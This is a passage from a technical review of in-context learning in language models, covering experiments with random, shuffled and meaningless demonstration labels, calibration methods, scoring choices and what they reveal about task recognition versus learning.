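A Bayesian model would make the same jump if its prior made "always cat" between 0.4 and about 38 times as likely as the usual mapping. That is a high prior for such a rule, but not an absurd one, since lists and tables that repeat one entry are common in web text. If some of the demonstrations were dogs labelled "cat", each of those would multiply the odds by 9.9, so a far smaller prior would be enough. The effect of position is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account, for the same reason as order effects in general.

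Liu's other argument rests on the previous section's finding that prompts with assorted nonsense labels left "dog" with almost no probability. When all eight labels were "foo" instead, models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the prompt as the complete list of permitted answers. A test with four animals only partly supports this. When Liu left "dog" out of the labels and kept "cat", "bird" and "fish", accuracy on dogs fell from at least 78% to 1% in Pythia-1B. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still got 44% and 46% right by using a word that was not in any demonstration, as one would expect if they had partly inferred the task "name the animal".

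In ordinary tests with more than two classes, a random draw of examples often leaves out a class. With four equally common classes and eight examples, at least one class is missing from 38% of draws, and the class of any particular query is missing from 10%. All eight examples are very unlikely to share a label.

In Pythia-1B, Liu also copied the activity of three attention layers (the parts of the network that pass information between words) from a run with balanced labels into a run with uniform ones. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced run. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu read off the answer each layer favoured. The middle layers favoured the right answer almost every time, even with uniform labels, and the later layers then overrode it. According to Liu, no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian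 formula averages over the answers of all candidate tasks, so a model could work out "dog" under the usual mapping and then give that mapping very little weight.

Calibration with "N/A" recovered only some of the lost accuracy. In Pythia-1B, it raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the cat and dog task, but left it at 0% on a negation task. The main comparison included only base models with at most 8 billion parameters. With a chat format, the gap between balanced and uniform labels shrank to 18 points in one instruction-tuned model and reversed in another.

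### Resemblance to the query

The subject matter of the examples drawn can also bias a model's answers, even when the labels are balanced and in the same order. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, showed this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and news articles in four classes: world, sports, business and technology. They made four sets of demonstrations, each with one article per class, chosen to give the set an overall theme. In the business set, for instance, the sports article was about a racing driver's contract and its value.

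They then averaged the probabilities that GPT-J gave to each class over 100 test articles, 25 from each class. An unbiased model would average about 25% for every class. The average for "business" was 34% after the business-themed set, compared with 25% to 28% after the other sets. Each of the other themed sets also raised the average for its own class, though the rise for "world" was small. One test article in the technology class was about video games. GPT-J labelled it "world" with no demonstrations, "business" after the business set and "sports" after the sports set.

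Jang and colleagues call this the demonstration shortcut: the model relies on what it already associates with the words in the demonstrations, rather than on the relation between inputs and labels. Their correction works like contextual calibration, but uses the demonstrations themselves in place of "N/A":

1. Take one demonstration out of the prompt, treat its input as a query, and record the probability the model gives to each label when it sees the remaining demonstrations.
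2. Do the same with the words of that input in random order, which keeps the words and destroys the sentence.
3. Repeat this for every demonstration and average all the results.
4. Divide the label probabilities for the real query by these averages and choose the label with the largest result.

In symbols, with K demonstrations, the corrected answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \text{all } K \text{ demonstrations})}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\lambda P_i(y) + (1-\lambda) P_{R(i)}(y)\right)}$$

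where $P_i$ is the result of step 1 for demonstration $i$, $P_{R(i)}$ is the result of step 2, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them (one half in most of the experiments).

Jang and colleagues tested the method on 27 datasets, using eight random demonstrations and repeating each test over five draws. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that here gives every class equal weight. The method raised GPT-J's average from 0.48 to 0.60 with the ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with arbitrary numbers as labels. A variant with "N/A" scored 0.49 with the ordinary labels and 0.38 with the arbitrary ones. Llama2 70B, a much larger model, gained 15% with ordinary labels and 9% with arbitrary ones.

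The correction is the same for every query that follows a given prompt, so it can remove a general bias towards one label but can't add knowledge of which inputs go with which label. Since the correction improved accuracy with arbitrary labels, GPT-J must already have learned more of the mapping from the pairs than its uncorrected answers showed. A random draw of examples can therefore hide what a model has learned, as well as make it appear to have learned something it hasn't.

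Some testers choose examples that resemble each query instead of drawing them at random. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, using four instruction-tuned models, nine classification datasets and five demonstrations per prompt. They checked each answer with and without demonstrations and sorted the gains by cause. Some gains came from answers that had fallen outside the permitted labels without demonstrations, and some from labels that had been written in a form the scoring program did not recognise. The rest, which they call discrimination, came from answers that were valid both times but changed from wrong to right, minus those that changed from right to wrong.

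With random draws, most of the improvement came from getting the models to use the permitted labels in the expected form. Discrimination was small and unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. An instruction listing the permitted labels helped three of the four models about as much as the demonstrations did.

Discrimination rose substantially when Long and colleagues retrieved the training examples closest in meaning to the query. To find out why, they used the true answers to restrict which examples could appear. Accuracy dropped when all the examples came from classes other than the right one, and it dropped further when those examples were similar to the query than when they were random. The models tended to give the query the label of the examples it resembled, which helps in ordinary retrieval because similar texts usually have the same label.

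A model that copies the label of a similar example uses the pairs, so this isn't task recognition in the strict sense, but the model doesn't need a rule that would work on a query unlike any of the examples. A random draw will sometimes contain a close match by luck, and the chance grows with the number of examples. When a tester disguises the words of the inputs, examples that happen to share disguised words with the query help in a similar way. Retrieving the examples nearest the query also makes single-label prompts common, since those examples often share a label, so the formula $2^{1-k}$ does not apply there.

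### Averaging over draws

The usual remedy is to average the results over several draws. If single draws have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent draws has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Li and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.25 points for the choice of examples, which averaging over five draws reduces to about 1.0 point. The difference between two conditions, each with its own five draws, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. An experiment meant to detect a loss of about a point from random labels therefore needs to use the same inputs in the same order under both conditions, so that most of the effect of the draw cancels out.

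Averaging over many draws removes the luck of any one draw, but not the accuracy lost by choosing examples at random. Suppose a model scores 90% on prompts that contain both labels and 50% on prompts that contain only one. If the labels are equally common, 12.5% of random four-example prompts contain only one label, so the model averages about 85%, and more draws won't raise that to 90%.

Averaging over draws doesn't separate a model that only recognises the task from one that learns it from the examples, since both score 90% with correct labels. The spread between draws doesn't separate them either. Pan and colleagues' equation for pure recognition requires only that the pairing of inputs and labels makes no difference. A new draw brings new inputs and often a new balance of labels, and both can change the answers of even a model that ignores the pairing. To test whether the pairing matters,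 an experimenter has to keep a draw's inputs and change their labels.

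## Experiments that randomise the labels

In 2022 Min and colleagues took randomly drawn demonstrations, kept the inputs, and replaced each label with one picked at random from the label space. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and the models still did much better than with no demonstrations. They concluded that the models were not relying on the pairing of inputs and labels. Later experiments found far larger drops, mostly because the researchers chose different tasks, scoring methods and numbers of demonstrations.

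Min and colleagues tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights: GPT-2 Large, MetaICL, GPT-J, two fairseq models, and GPT-3. MetaICL is GPT-2 Large after extra training on many labelled datasets laid out as few-shot prompts. The tests covered 26 datasets, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. Sixteen were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ten were multiple-choice tasks. Prompts had 16 demonstrations by default, and the team averaged results over five draws of demonstrations. Limited resources restricted tests of the two largest models to six datasets and three draws. The team scored classification by F1 and multiple choice by accuracy.

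### Direct and channel scoring

Each model took the tests under two scoring methods. In direct scoring, the ordinary method, the model reads the demonstrations and the query, and the tester compares the probabilities of the permitted labels. Channel scoring reverses the prompt. Each demonstration has its label first and its input second. The tester then puts each permitted label in turn at the end of the prompt and measures how probable the query is as the text that follows:

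$$\text{direct:}\quad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{test}})$$

$$\text{channel:}\quad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(x_{\text{test}} \mid y_1, x_1, \dots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

Bayes' rule justifies the reversal. $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)P(y)$, so if the tester treats all labels as equally likely beforehand, the label that makes the query most probable is also the most probable label given the query. If a model gives "I laughed all the way home" a probability of four in a trillion after "positive" and one in a trillion after "negative", the channel answer is "positive", because only the relative size of the two probabilities matters.

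*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) introduced channel scoring for few-shot prompts. With GPT-2 Large and 16 film reviews as demonstrations, accuracy averaged 58.9% under direct scoring and 85.0% under channel scoring. The worst of 20 runs scored 50.6% under direct scoring and 83.1% under channel scoring. This matters for random-label experiments because accuracy that is already close to chance with correct labels can barely fall when the labels are randomised.

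### The cost of random labels

Random labels lowered the scores of Min and colleagues' models by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 points in multiple choice. MetaICL's scores fell by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. The team gave every label an equal chance of being picked, which also changed the label balance in datasets where one class is more common. When the team picked random labels in their true proportions instead, the drop in classification under channel scoring shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J.

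The team also varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 32. The gap in scores between correct and random labels stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, except in classification with four demonstrations, where it was 4.4 points. Scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations with either kind of label.

Another experiment varied the share of correct labels on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of the gain in multiple choice. It lost nearly 10 points in classification, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

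### Four parts of a demonstration

If the pairing adds so little, the gain must come from something else in the demonstrations. Min and colleagues distinguished four parts:

- **Mapping:** whether each input has its correct label.
- **Input distribution:** the kind of text the inputs are.
- **Label space:** the set of labels that appear.
- **Format:** the repeated pattern of an input followed by a label.

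They then built prompts that lacked one or more of these parts.

| Demonstrations | Format | Label space | Input distribution | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Random labels | kept | kept | kept | removed |
| Unrelated sentences with random labels | kept | kept | removed | removed |
| Random English words as labels | kept | removed | kept | removed |
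| Inputs only | removed | removed | kept | removed |
| Labels only | removed | kept | removed | removed |

In the financial news dataset, for example, one correct demonstration pairs a sentence about rising circulation revenue in Finland with "positive". In the version with unrelated sentences, a description of a colour-printed lithograph replaces the news sentence. In the version with random words as labels, "positive" becomes "unanimity".

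The unrelated sentences came from a large collection of web text and were about as long as the test inputs. The fair comparison is with random labels, since neither prompt contains a mapping from inputs to labels. Unrelated sentences lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points for GPT-J under both scoring methods and for MetaICL under channel scoring, but MetaICL with direct scoring was nearly unaffected. In multiple choice, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse with unrelated sentences than with no demonstrations.

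Under direct scoring, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels. Under channel scoring the drop was 0 to 2 points, and some scores rose. Min and colleagues suggest that seeing the permitted labels helps only under direct scoring because only direct scoring requires the model to produce a label. *In-Context Fixation* found that accuracy under direct scoring is almost entirely lost when every label is the same, which fits this explanation.

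Prompts with only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Demonstrations that paired inputs with labels helped much more, even when one half of each pair was uninformative. When the inputs were unrelated sentences, MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. When the labels were random words, models with channel scoring kept 75% to 87% of their gains.

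All these variants have random labels, so they measure how much the inputs matter when there is no rule linking them to the labels. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the inputs and kept the labels correct. They put 32 film-review demonstrations in the prompt and replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited versions. For example, in a sentence that praised a film, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and the label from "positive" to "negative".

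Qiu and colleagues averaged over 100 random choices of which demonstrations to replace, and tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, including Gemma-4. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in every family, in some cases below the score with no demonstrations, even though every prompt included an instruction that named the task and the two permitted answers. They suggest that a prompt full of negated sentences leads a model to reverse the sentiment of ordinary sentences too. The kind of text in the demonstrations can therefore affect the answers in ways other than identifying the task.

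### The limits of the original finding

Min and colleagues reported exceptions. On the financial news dataset, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels, and there were also clear losses on a few hate-speech datasets. They tested only classification and multiple choice, because in open-ended writing it is hard to break the link between question and answer while keeping the answers realistic. They also warned that models might make more use of correct labels in artificial tasks than in standard benchmarks.

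They doubt only that models learn in the strict sense. Their experiments with the four parts are evidence that models do learn in the broad sense. They also concluded that a tester who has no labelled data can get close to the few-shot score by pairing unlabelled inputs with random labels.

In their reply to the paper's reviewers, they wrote that they expected the finding to hold only if the model had already learned some of the mapping in training. They thought random labels were very unlikely to work where training offered little of the mapping.

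### Measuring how much correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that averaging over many datasets had hidden large effects. They tested GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, on 17 classification datasets. Their prompts again had 16 demonstrations, and they made five draws, but they used mainly direct scoring and reported accuracy.

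They proposed two measures. The first, sensitivity, comes from fitting a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changes:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here $y$ is accuracy, $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, and the slope $\beta_1$ is the sensitivity. Sensitivity was as high as 0.309 across the 17 datasets. At that slope, going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points. In a two-class task, however, making every label wrong swaps the labels, so sensitivity reflects both the loss of a rule and the effect of teaching the opposite one.

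The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio or GLER, uses random labels:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{GT}} - y_{\text{RL}}}{y_{\text{GT}} - y_{\emptyset}}$$

The three scores are the accuracy with correct labels ($y_{\text{GT}}$), with random labels ($y_{\text{RL}}$) and with no demonstrations ($y_{\emptyset}$). The ratio is 0 if random labels do as well as correct ones, and 1 if they lose the entire gain from the demonstrations. Yoo and colleagues clip the ratio to between 0 and 1. The ratios below are calculated from their published accuracies. The table also includes their results for shuffled labels, which reassign the correct labels to different inputs in the prompt and so keep the label balance the same.

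| Task and model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | Shuffled labels | GLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 0.24 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-J | 75.5% | 90.3% | 53.6% | 64.0% | 1 (2.48 before the limit) |
| Question types (TREC), GPT-NeoX | 21.2% | 67.4% | 42.6% | 36.2% | 0.54 |
| Financial news, GPT-NeoX | 21.9% | 80.2% | 33.6% | 57.6% | 0.80 |
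| Hate speech, GPT-NeoX | 89.5% | 85.0% | 71.3% | 89.5% | 0 (about −3 before the limit) |

GPT-NeoX and GPT-J reached similar accuracy on film reviews with correct labels, but with random labels GPT-NeoX's accuracy fell by about 3 points and GPT-J's by about 37. A single average over models and datasets would hide this difference.

The hate-speech result shows how label balance can distort both measures. About nine in ten posts in the test set belong to one class, so a model that always gave that label would score 89.5%, which is what GPT-NeoX scored with no demonstrations. Correct demonstrations made it slightly worse, so the ratio is 0 even though random labels lowered accuracy by a further 14 points. With every label wrong, accuracy fell to 13.2%, and hate speech had the highest sensitivity of any dataset, 0.815. Much of this fall may come from label balance, because wrong labels remove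 the common label from nearly all the demonstrations, whereas shuffled labels kept the balance and accuracy didn't fall at all.

For financial news, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy by 46.6 points and shuffled labels lowered it by 22.6, so roughly half the loss from random labels came from the change in label balance. Random labels lowered F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, by 34 points, and shuffled labels lowered it by 32. The effect of the mapping therefore looks much larger by F1 than by accuracy.

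Yoo and colleagues also tested for this problem by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for the uneven datasets. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

The scoring method made a difference too. On average, models were less sensitive to wrong labels under channel scoring. The nearly 14 points that GPT-J lost on financial news in Min and colleagues' tests came from channel scoring and F1. In Yoo and colleagues' direct-scoring tests, the same model's F1 on the same dataset fell from 55.1 to 19.1, or 36 points. (The two teams' prompts also differed in small ways.)

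Calibration and more detailed task descriptions reduced sensitivity, while increasing the number of demonstrations from one to 16 raised it. Sensitivity rose with model size up to about 6 billion weights and then levelled off. Where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models mostly struggled to beat guessing even with correct labels.

### Random labels at every prompt length

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with much longer prompts. They tested ten models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the context window. For LLaMA-2, the maximum was 140 film reviews or 45 news articles.

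Kossen and colleagues used a single pass through a prompt with 140 demonstrations to get the model's answers after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 139 demonstrations. One pass is enough because a model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, including the positions just before the demonstrations' labels. They repeated this for 500 random sets of demonstrations. They drew the random labels from the training data, which keeps the label balance about right on average.

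The table gives the average drop from random labels at the longest prompts, in accuracy points and in log-likelihood. The task in RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 log-likelihood | AG News accuracy | AG News log-likelihood | RTE accuracy | RTE log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 28.4 | 0.42 | 13.4 | 0.53 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
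| LLaMA-2 70B | 34.8 | 0.51 | 24.4 | 0.80 | 14.0 | 0.22 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 3.6 | 0.13 | 8.2 | 0.15 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Falcon 40B | 20.2 | 0.34 | 49.4 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

A loss of 0.51 in log-likelihood means that the geometric average of the probability of the right answer fell to about 60% of its former value, because $e^{-0.51} \approx 0.60$. A loss of 0.80 means it fell to about 45%. LLaMA-2 70B lost log-likelihood on all nine tasks. The other models' losses were also nearly always statistically significant when correct demonstrations had helped them beat guessing.

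Log-likelihood is more sensitive than accuracy because it changes whenever the model's confidence does. On film reviews, Falcon 7B Instruct's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, or 2.6 times the standard error of 1.4, while its log-likelihood fell by 0.13, or 13 times the standard error of 0.01. Both measures fell substantially in most of the larger models.

Kossen and colleagues also found some sign of task recognition. For the small Falcon models, log-likelihood sometimes improved as the number of randomly labelled film reviews grew, though less than with correct labels. Models can't learn the mapping from random labels, so the Falcon models must have gained something else from the demonstrations.

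### Why the results differ

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect:

1. They did not measure probabilities, which are more sensitive to random labels than accuracy is.
2. They used 16 demonstrations, and the effect of random labels grows with longer prompts.
3. Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly.
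4. On some tasks their models may have been close to guessing.

The choice of measure can't be the main reason, since accuracy itself fell by up to 49 points in Kossen and colleagues' experiment. Prompt length is more plausible, and Lin and Lee also found that random labels did more harm beyond 32 demonstrations. But Min and colleagues tested two of their models with up to 32 demonstrations and still found gaps of under two points.

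Model size explains only part of the difference. Pan and colleagues likewise found that the gap between correct and random labels grew with size, but LLaMA-2 7B, barely larger than GPT-J, lost 28 points on film reviews with random labels. Size mattered most on tasks that compare two sentences, where the smaller models often did no better than guessing.

The fourth reason has the most support. Min and colleagues noted that GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model, under direct scoring, did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Their choice of datasets probably contributed. Three of Kossen and colleagues' nine tasks (film reviews, news topics, and telling subjective from objective sentences) were not among Min and colleagues' 26. LLaMA-2 7B lost an average of 27 points of accuracy on those three. On the four tasks that compare two sentences, all of which were among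 the 26, it lost an average of 4 points, close to the 2.6 that Min and colleagues reported.

The datasets are only part of the explanation, because Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, used the same 16 classification datasets with newer models and got a different result. They tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Four of the models were wholly or partly state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier word. The prompts had 4 to 32 demonstrations, and the scores were averages over five draws.

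Performance varied strongly with the share of correct labels, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found. Adding demonstrations helped only when most of the labels were correct, and hurt performance when a quarter or fewer were. These models are much smaller than GPT-3, so labels can matter even in smaller models. Wang and colleagues used direct scoring, which Yoo and colleagues had found to be more sensitive to wrong labels, but the newer models' training may also have contributed to the different result.

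### What a small or a large loss can show

If a model stays accurate when the labels in its prompt are randomised, it must already have had a usable mapping from inputs to labels, because the prompt doesn't contain one. That is good evidence of prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can't learn from pairs, because random labels contain no consistent rule that it could learn or that would compete with the one it already has. A model that could learn an insurer's private system for sorting letters might still ignore random labels on film reviews, because it can already classify the reviews.

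A large drop in accuracy with random labels is also ambiguous. The model may have been getting its answers from the correct pairs, or the random labels may have done harm of their own, for example because the model inferred that answers in this prompt are arbitrary and imitated them. Kossen and colleagues suggest that capable models might do this in question answering.

The score with no demonstrations helps to separate lost learning from harm done by the wrong labels. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy was 75.5% with no demonstrations, 90.3% with correct ones and 53.6% with randomly labelled ones. Random labels therefore lowered accuracy by 36.7 points from its level with correct labels. Correct demonstrations had added only 14.8 points, so at least 21.9 points of the drop can't be lost learning. Two of Wang and colleagues' models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, gained little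 from correct labels on the 16 classification datasets but lost a great deal of accuracy when every label was wrong.

A fall in log-likelihood shows that the pairing affects the model's answers. This rules out pure task recognition as Pan and colleagues define it, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from correct pairs. The imaginary Bayesian model from the worked example starts out almost certain of the usual mapping and learns next to nothing from correct demonstrations. If it were given 140 random labels, wrong labels would outnumber correct ones by at least four in 40% of draws, and the model would then answer by the opposite rule. On average, its accuracy would fall by 32 points and its log-likelihood by nearly 0.6. When LLaMA-2 70B was given 140 randomly labelled film reviews, its accuracy fell by 34.8 points and its log-likelihood by 0.51.

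## Experiments with labels that mean nothing for the task

Meaningless labels remove the familiar label words but keep the rule in the prompt, so a model has to infer from the example pairs which label goes with praise. Random labels instead keep the familiar words and remove the rule.

When labels mean nothing for the task, scoring above chance is a sign that the model learned from the example pairs, because it is hard to do without using them. A score above chance is also easier to interpret than the drop in accuracy that random labels cause.

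### Building the prompts

Pan and colleagues built their prompts as follows:

1. Replace the label words with digits, letters or symbols such as "@" and "#".
2. Draw a new assignment of these characters to the classes for every test item.
3. Strip the template of words that give away the task, such as "Sentiment:".
4. Count an answer as right if it is the character that stands for the correct class in that prompt.

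One prompt might look like this, and in the next prompt praise might be "0":

```
A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
1

Two hours I will never get back.
0

I laughed all the way home.
```

Averaging over random label assignments is necessary because models associate "0" with negative text, as Pan and colleagues found. Suppose a model learns nothing from the example pairs but, because of this association, answers "0" to most complaints and "1" to most praise, scoring 80% when "0" stands for negative. A tester who always used that assignment would mistake the 80% for learning. Under the opposite assignment the same answers score 20%, so the average over random assignments is 50%.

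The same reasoning covers any model that ignores the pairing. If a prompt has equal numbers of each label, such a model gives the same answer under both assignments, and only one of them can be right. (Unequal numbers leave a loophole. A model that saw twelve favourable reviews, four unfavourable ones, twelve 1s and four 0s could in principle match the common label to the common class without looking at the pairs.)

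Labels that mean nothing for the task can still be associated with each other. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026), a study of image classification, reports that a model that has seen one example labelled "Foo" already gives some probability to "Bar" as the next label, and vice versa. This is probably because programmers use the two words together as placeholders. Switching to "Rud" and "Baz" improved performance. The association between "foo" and "bar" gives the model no information about which word goes with which class, but it can distort scores when there are few examples.

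### Recognition and learning as models grow

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. They tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, OPT models with 350 million to 66 billion, and LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion. They drew a new random set of demonstrations for each test item and averaged the scores over three templates.

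Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3, with eight demonstrations, scored about 10 points above guessing, and the smallest OPT model scored about 5 points above. It seems that small models can already recognise a task and that larger ones are not much better at it.

With meaningless labels, small models scored about the same however many demonstrations they saw, while large models improved steeply. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct labels. LLaMA-65B did not reach its accuracy with correct labels but was still improving. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored much higher than they did with random labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* reported similar results using "foo" and "bar" as labels.

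In tests of GPT-3 models with 32 demonstrations and meaningless labels, scores rose faster with model size on sentiment datasets than on datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Digits and letters worked better as labels than symbols did, perhaps because they are more common in training text.

Pan and colleagues emphasize the point where accuracy with meaningless labels overtakes accuracy with random ones, which they call a "paradigm shift". This comparison is less informative than it looks because the two conditions differ in more than their labels. The random-label prompts kept natural templates such as "The sentiment is", whereas the meaningless-label prompts had none. Also, when the assignment of labels to classes is redrawn, a model starts at chance with meaningless labels, but with random labels it still has its prior. The crossing point therefore depends partly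 on how good the prior is for the chosen datasets. The rise in accuracy with meaningless labels as example pairs are added is better evidence of learning, since it doesn't rely on this comparison.

Kossen and colleagues also found that models learn arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than swapped ones, which is the order the Bayesian account predicts. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) likewise reports that a model needed more demonstrations to work out the categories when letters replaced their names.

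### The choice of label and the number of examples

Some labels fall between a descriptive word like "positive" and an arbitrary one like "1". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) compared three pairs of labels for detecting hate speech in tweets, using GPT-J and eight demonstrations. The most descriptive pair, "neutral" and "hate", biased the model's answers badly, while "X" and "Y" avoided the bias. Yet "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results once the researchers had corrected for the bias. "Favor" and "against", which might seem a sensible choice, did worse than "X" and "Y".

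Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, studied the whole range from unsuitable words to good ones. They proposed that a model's answer combines two separate factors:

$$p(\tau(y) \mid x, D_\tau) \propto q(\tau(y) \mid x, D_\tau)\; p(\tau(y) \mid x)$$

Here $\tau(y)$ is the word that stands for class $y$, and $D_\tau$ is the set of demonstrations labelled with these words. The last factor is the prior, the probability of the word given only the query $x$. The factor $q$ is the demonstrations' contribution, and the hypothesis is that it hardly depends on which words the tester chooses.

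An automatic search produced label sets of varying quality. It maximises the log-probability of the correct label words on K labelled sentences, with no demonstrations. The search starts with a random word for each class. It then takes one class at a time, tries every other candidate word while holding the other classes' words fixed, and keeps the best word if it raises the score. It stops when no change raises the score. With few sentences, the search overfits and finds odd words. For a task with the classes fear, anger and happiness, the search with Llama 3.1 70B found "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy" at K = 10, "panic", "rage" and "Cheers" at K = 40, and "fear", "angry" and "happy" at K = 70.

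They then tested the label sets on new sentences with 0 to 40 demonstrations, using Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and averaging over ten draws. Without demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 33% (chance) to 87% on three classes and from 20% to 76% on five. Demonstrations added 0 to 25 percentage points. Label sets that started at 40% to 60% gained the most, 15 to 25 points. Sets that started high gained little because they were already near the model's best accuracy. For example, one set rose from 84% to 87% with the 70B model.

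The label sets that gave higher accuracy without demonstrations mostly still did so with them. With three classes and 40 demonstrations, the rank correlation between accuracy with and without demonstrations was about 0.91 for the two larger models and 0.63 for the smallest.

This supports a weaker claim than the formula makes. If demonstrations contributed equally whatever the label words were, a label set that starts at chance because the model's prior is neutral should improve a lot. Most such sets barely improved, and with five classes their curves were often flat. Either the words' prior was misleading rather than neutral, or the model also learns less from demonstrations whose labels make no sense. Marinescu and colleagues themselves found that learning speed depended on both the label set and model size.

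They still offer a useful explanation of Pan and colleagues' small models, arguing that these models did learn from meaningless labels but started too far behind to catch up with their own random-label scores. With three classes, even the 1B model they tested generally improved with more demonstrations. This suggests that the ability to learn from input-label pairs grows gradually with model size. However, none of their label sets was truly meaningless, because the search chose the words to fit the classes.

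### Competition during training

Since small models can recognise tasks and large ones can also learn them, the two abilities might develop one after the other in training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for this pattern in checkpoints, which are saved copies of partly trained models. They tested 16 checkpoints and the final version of each of eleven models with up to 12 billion weights. They used the same 16 datasets as Pan and colleagues, with 16 demonstrations, and measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with symbols as labels.

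Competition here means that one score rose and the other fell between neighbouring checkpoints, each by more than one point. This happened in 37.5% of the intervals for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B and in 56% for MiniCPM-2B. The intensity of competition was the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. Models with a higher average intensity tended to have lower few-shot accuracy at the end of training (correlation −0.591). Within the Pythia family, larger models had less intense competition, except for Pythia-1B.

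These numbers are only weak evidence of "competition". Two scores that drifted up and down independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, so 37.5% does not suggest a trade-off, and 56% is only nine intervals out of 16. The figure for Pythia-6.9B also depended on the number of checkpoints. It was 12.5% when Wang and colleagues used 8 checkpoints instead of 16, and 53% when they used 32. The correlation is weak evidence too, because even if it includes all eleven models, chance would produce one at least as strong more than 5% of the time.

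Their other experiment is more informative. They took the Pythia-1B checkpoint that was best with random labels and the one that was best with symbols, and averaged their predictions, weighting each checkpoint by how far it beat guessing. The combination reached 56.25%, compared with 44.55% for Pythia-1B on ordinary few-shot prompts and 51.74% for Pythia-12B. But two checkpoints picked at random reached 52.66% when combined, so more than two thirds of the gain over the ordinary prompt came from combining answers to two different prompts, one that kept the familiar labels and one that kept the rule, rather than from choosing the best checkpoints. The two prompts must lead to different mistakes, as they would if they drew on partly separate abilities.

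### Recognise, then relabel

A model could pass Pan and colleagues' test while learning very little from the examples. Although the labels are meaningless, the inputs are ordinary film reviews. The model might recognise from the reviews that the task is probably about sentiment, judge each one as "positive" or "negative" as it would have without any examples, and use the pairs only to find out that "1" stands for positive. All its skill in judging reviews would then come from training. This would be an example of the advanced task recognition that Pan and colleagues allow for.

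*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights on prompts with invented labels. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping its label, shifted the log-probability gap between the right and wrong answers by 2.87, a factor of about 18 in the odds. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class shifted the gap by only 0.08. The answer therefore depended on the class of each demonstration's sentence and hardly at all on its wording. The attention heads that carry the class information needed only one dimension to store it.

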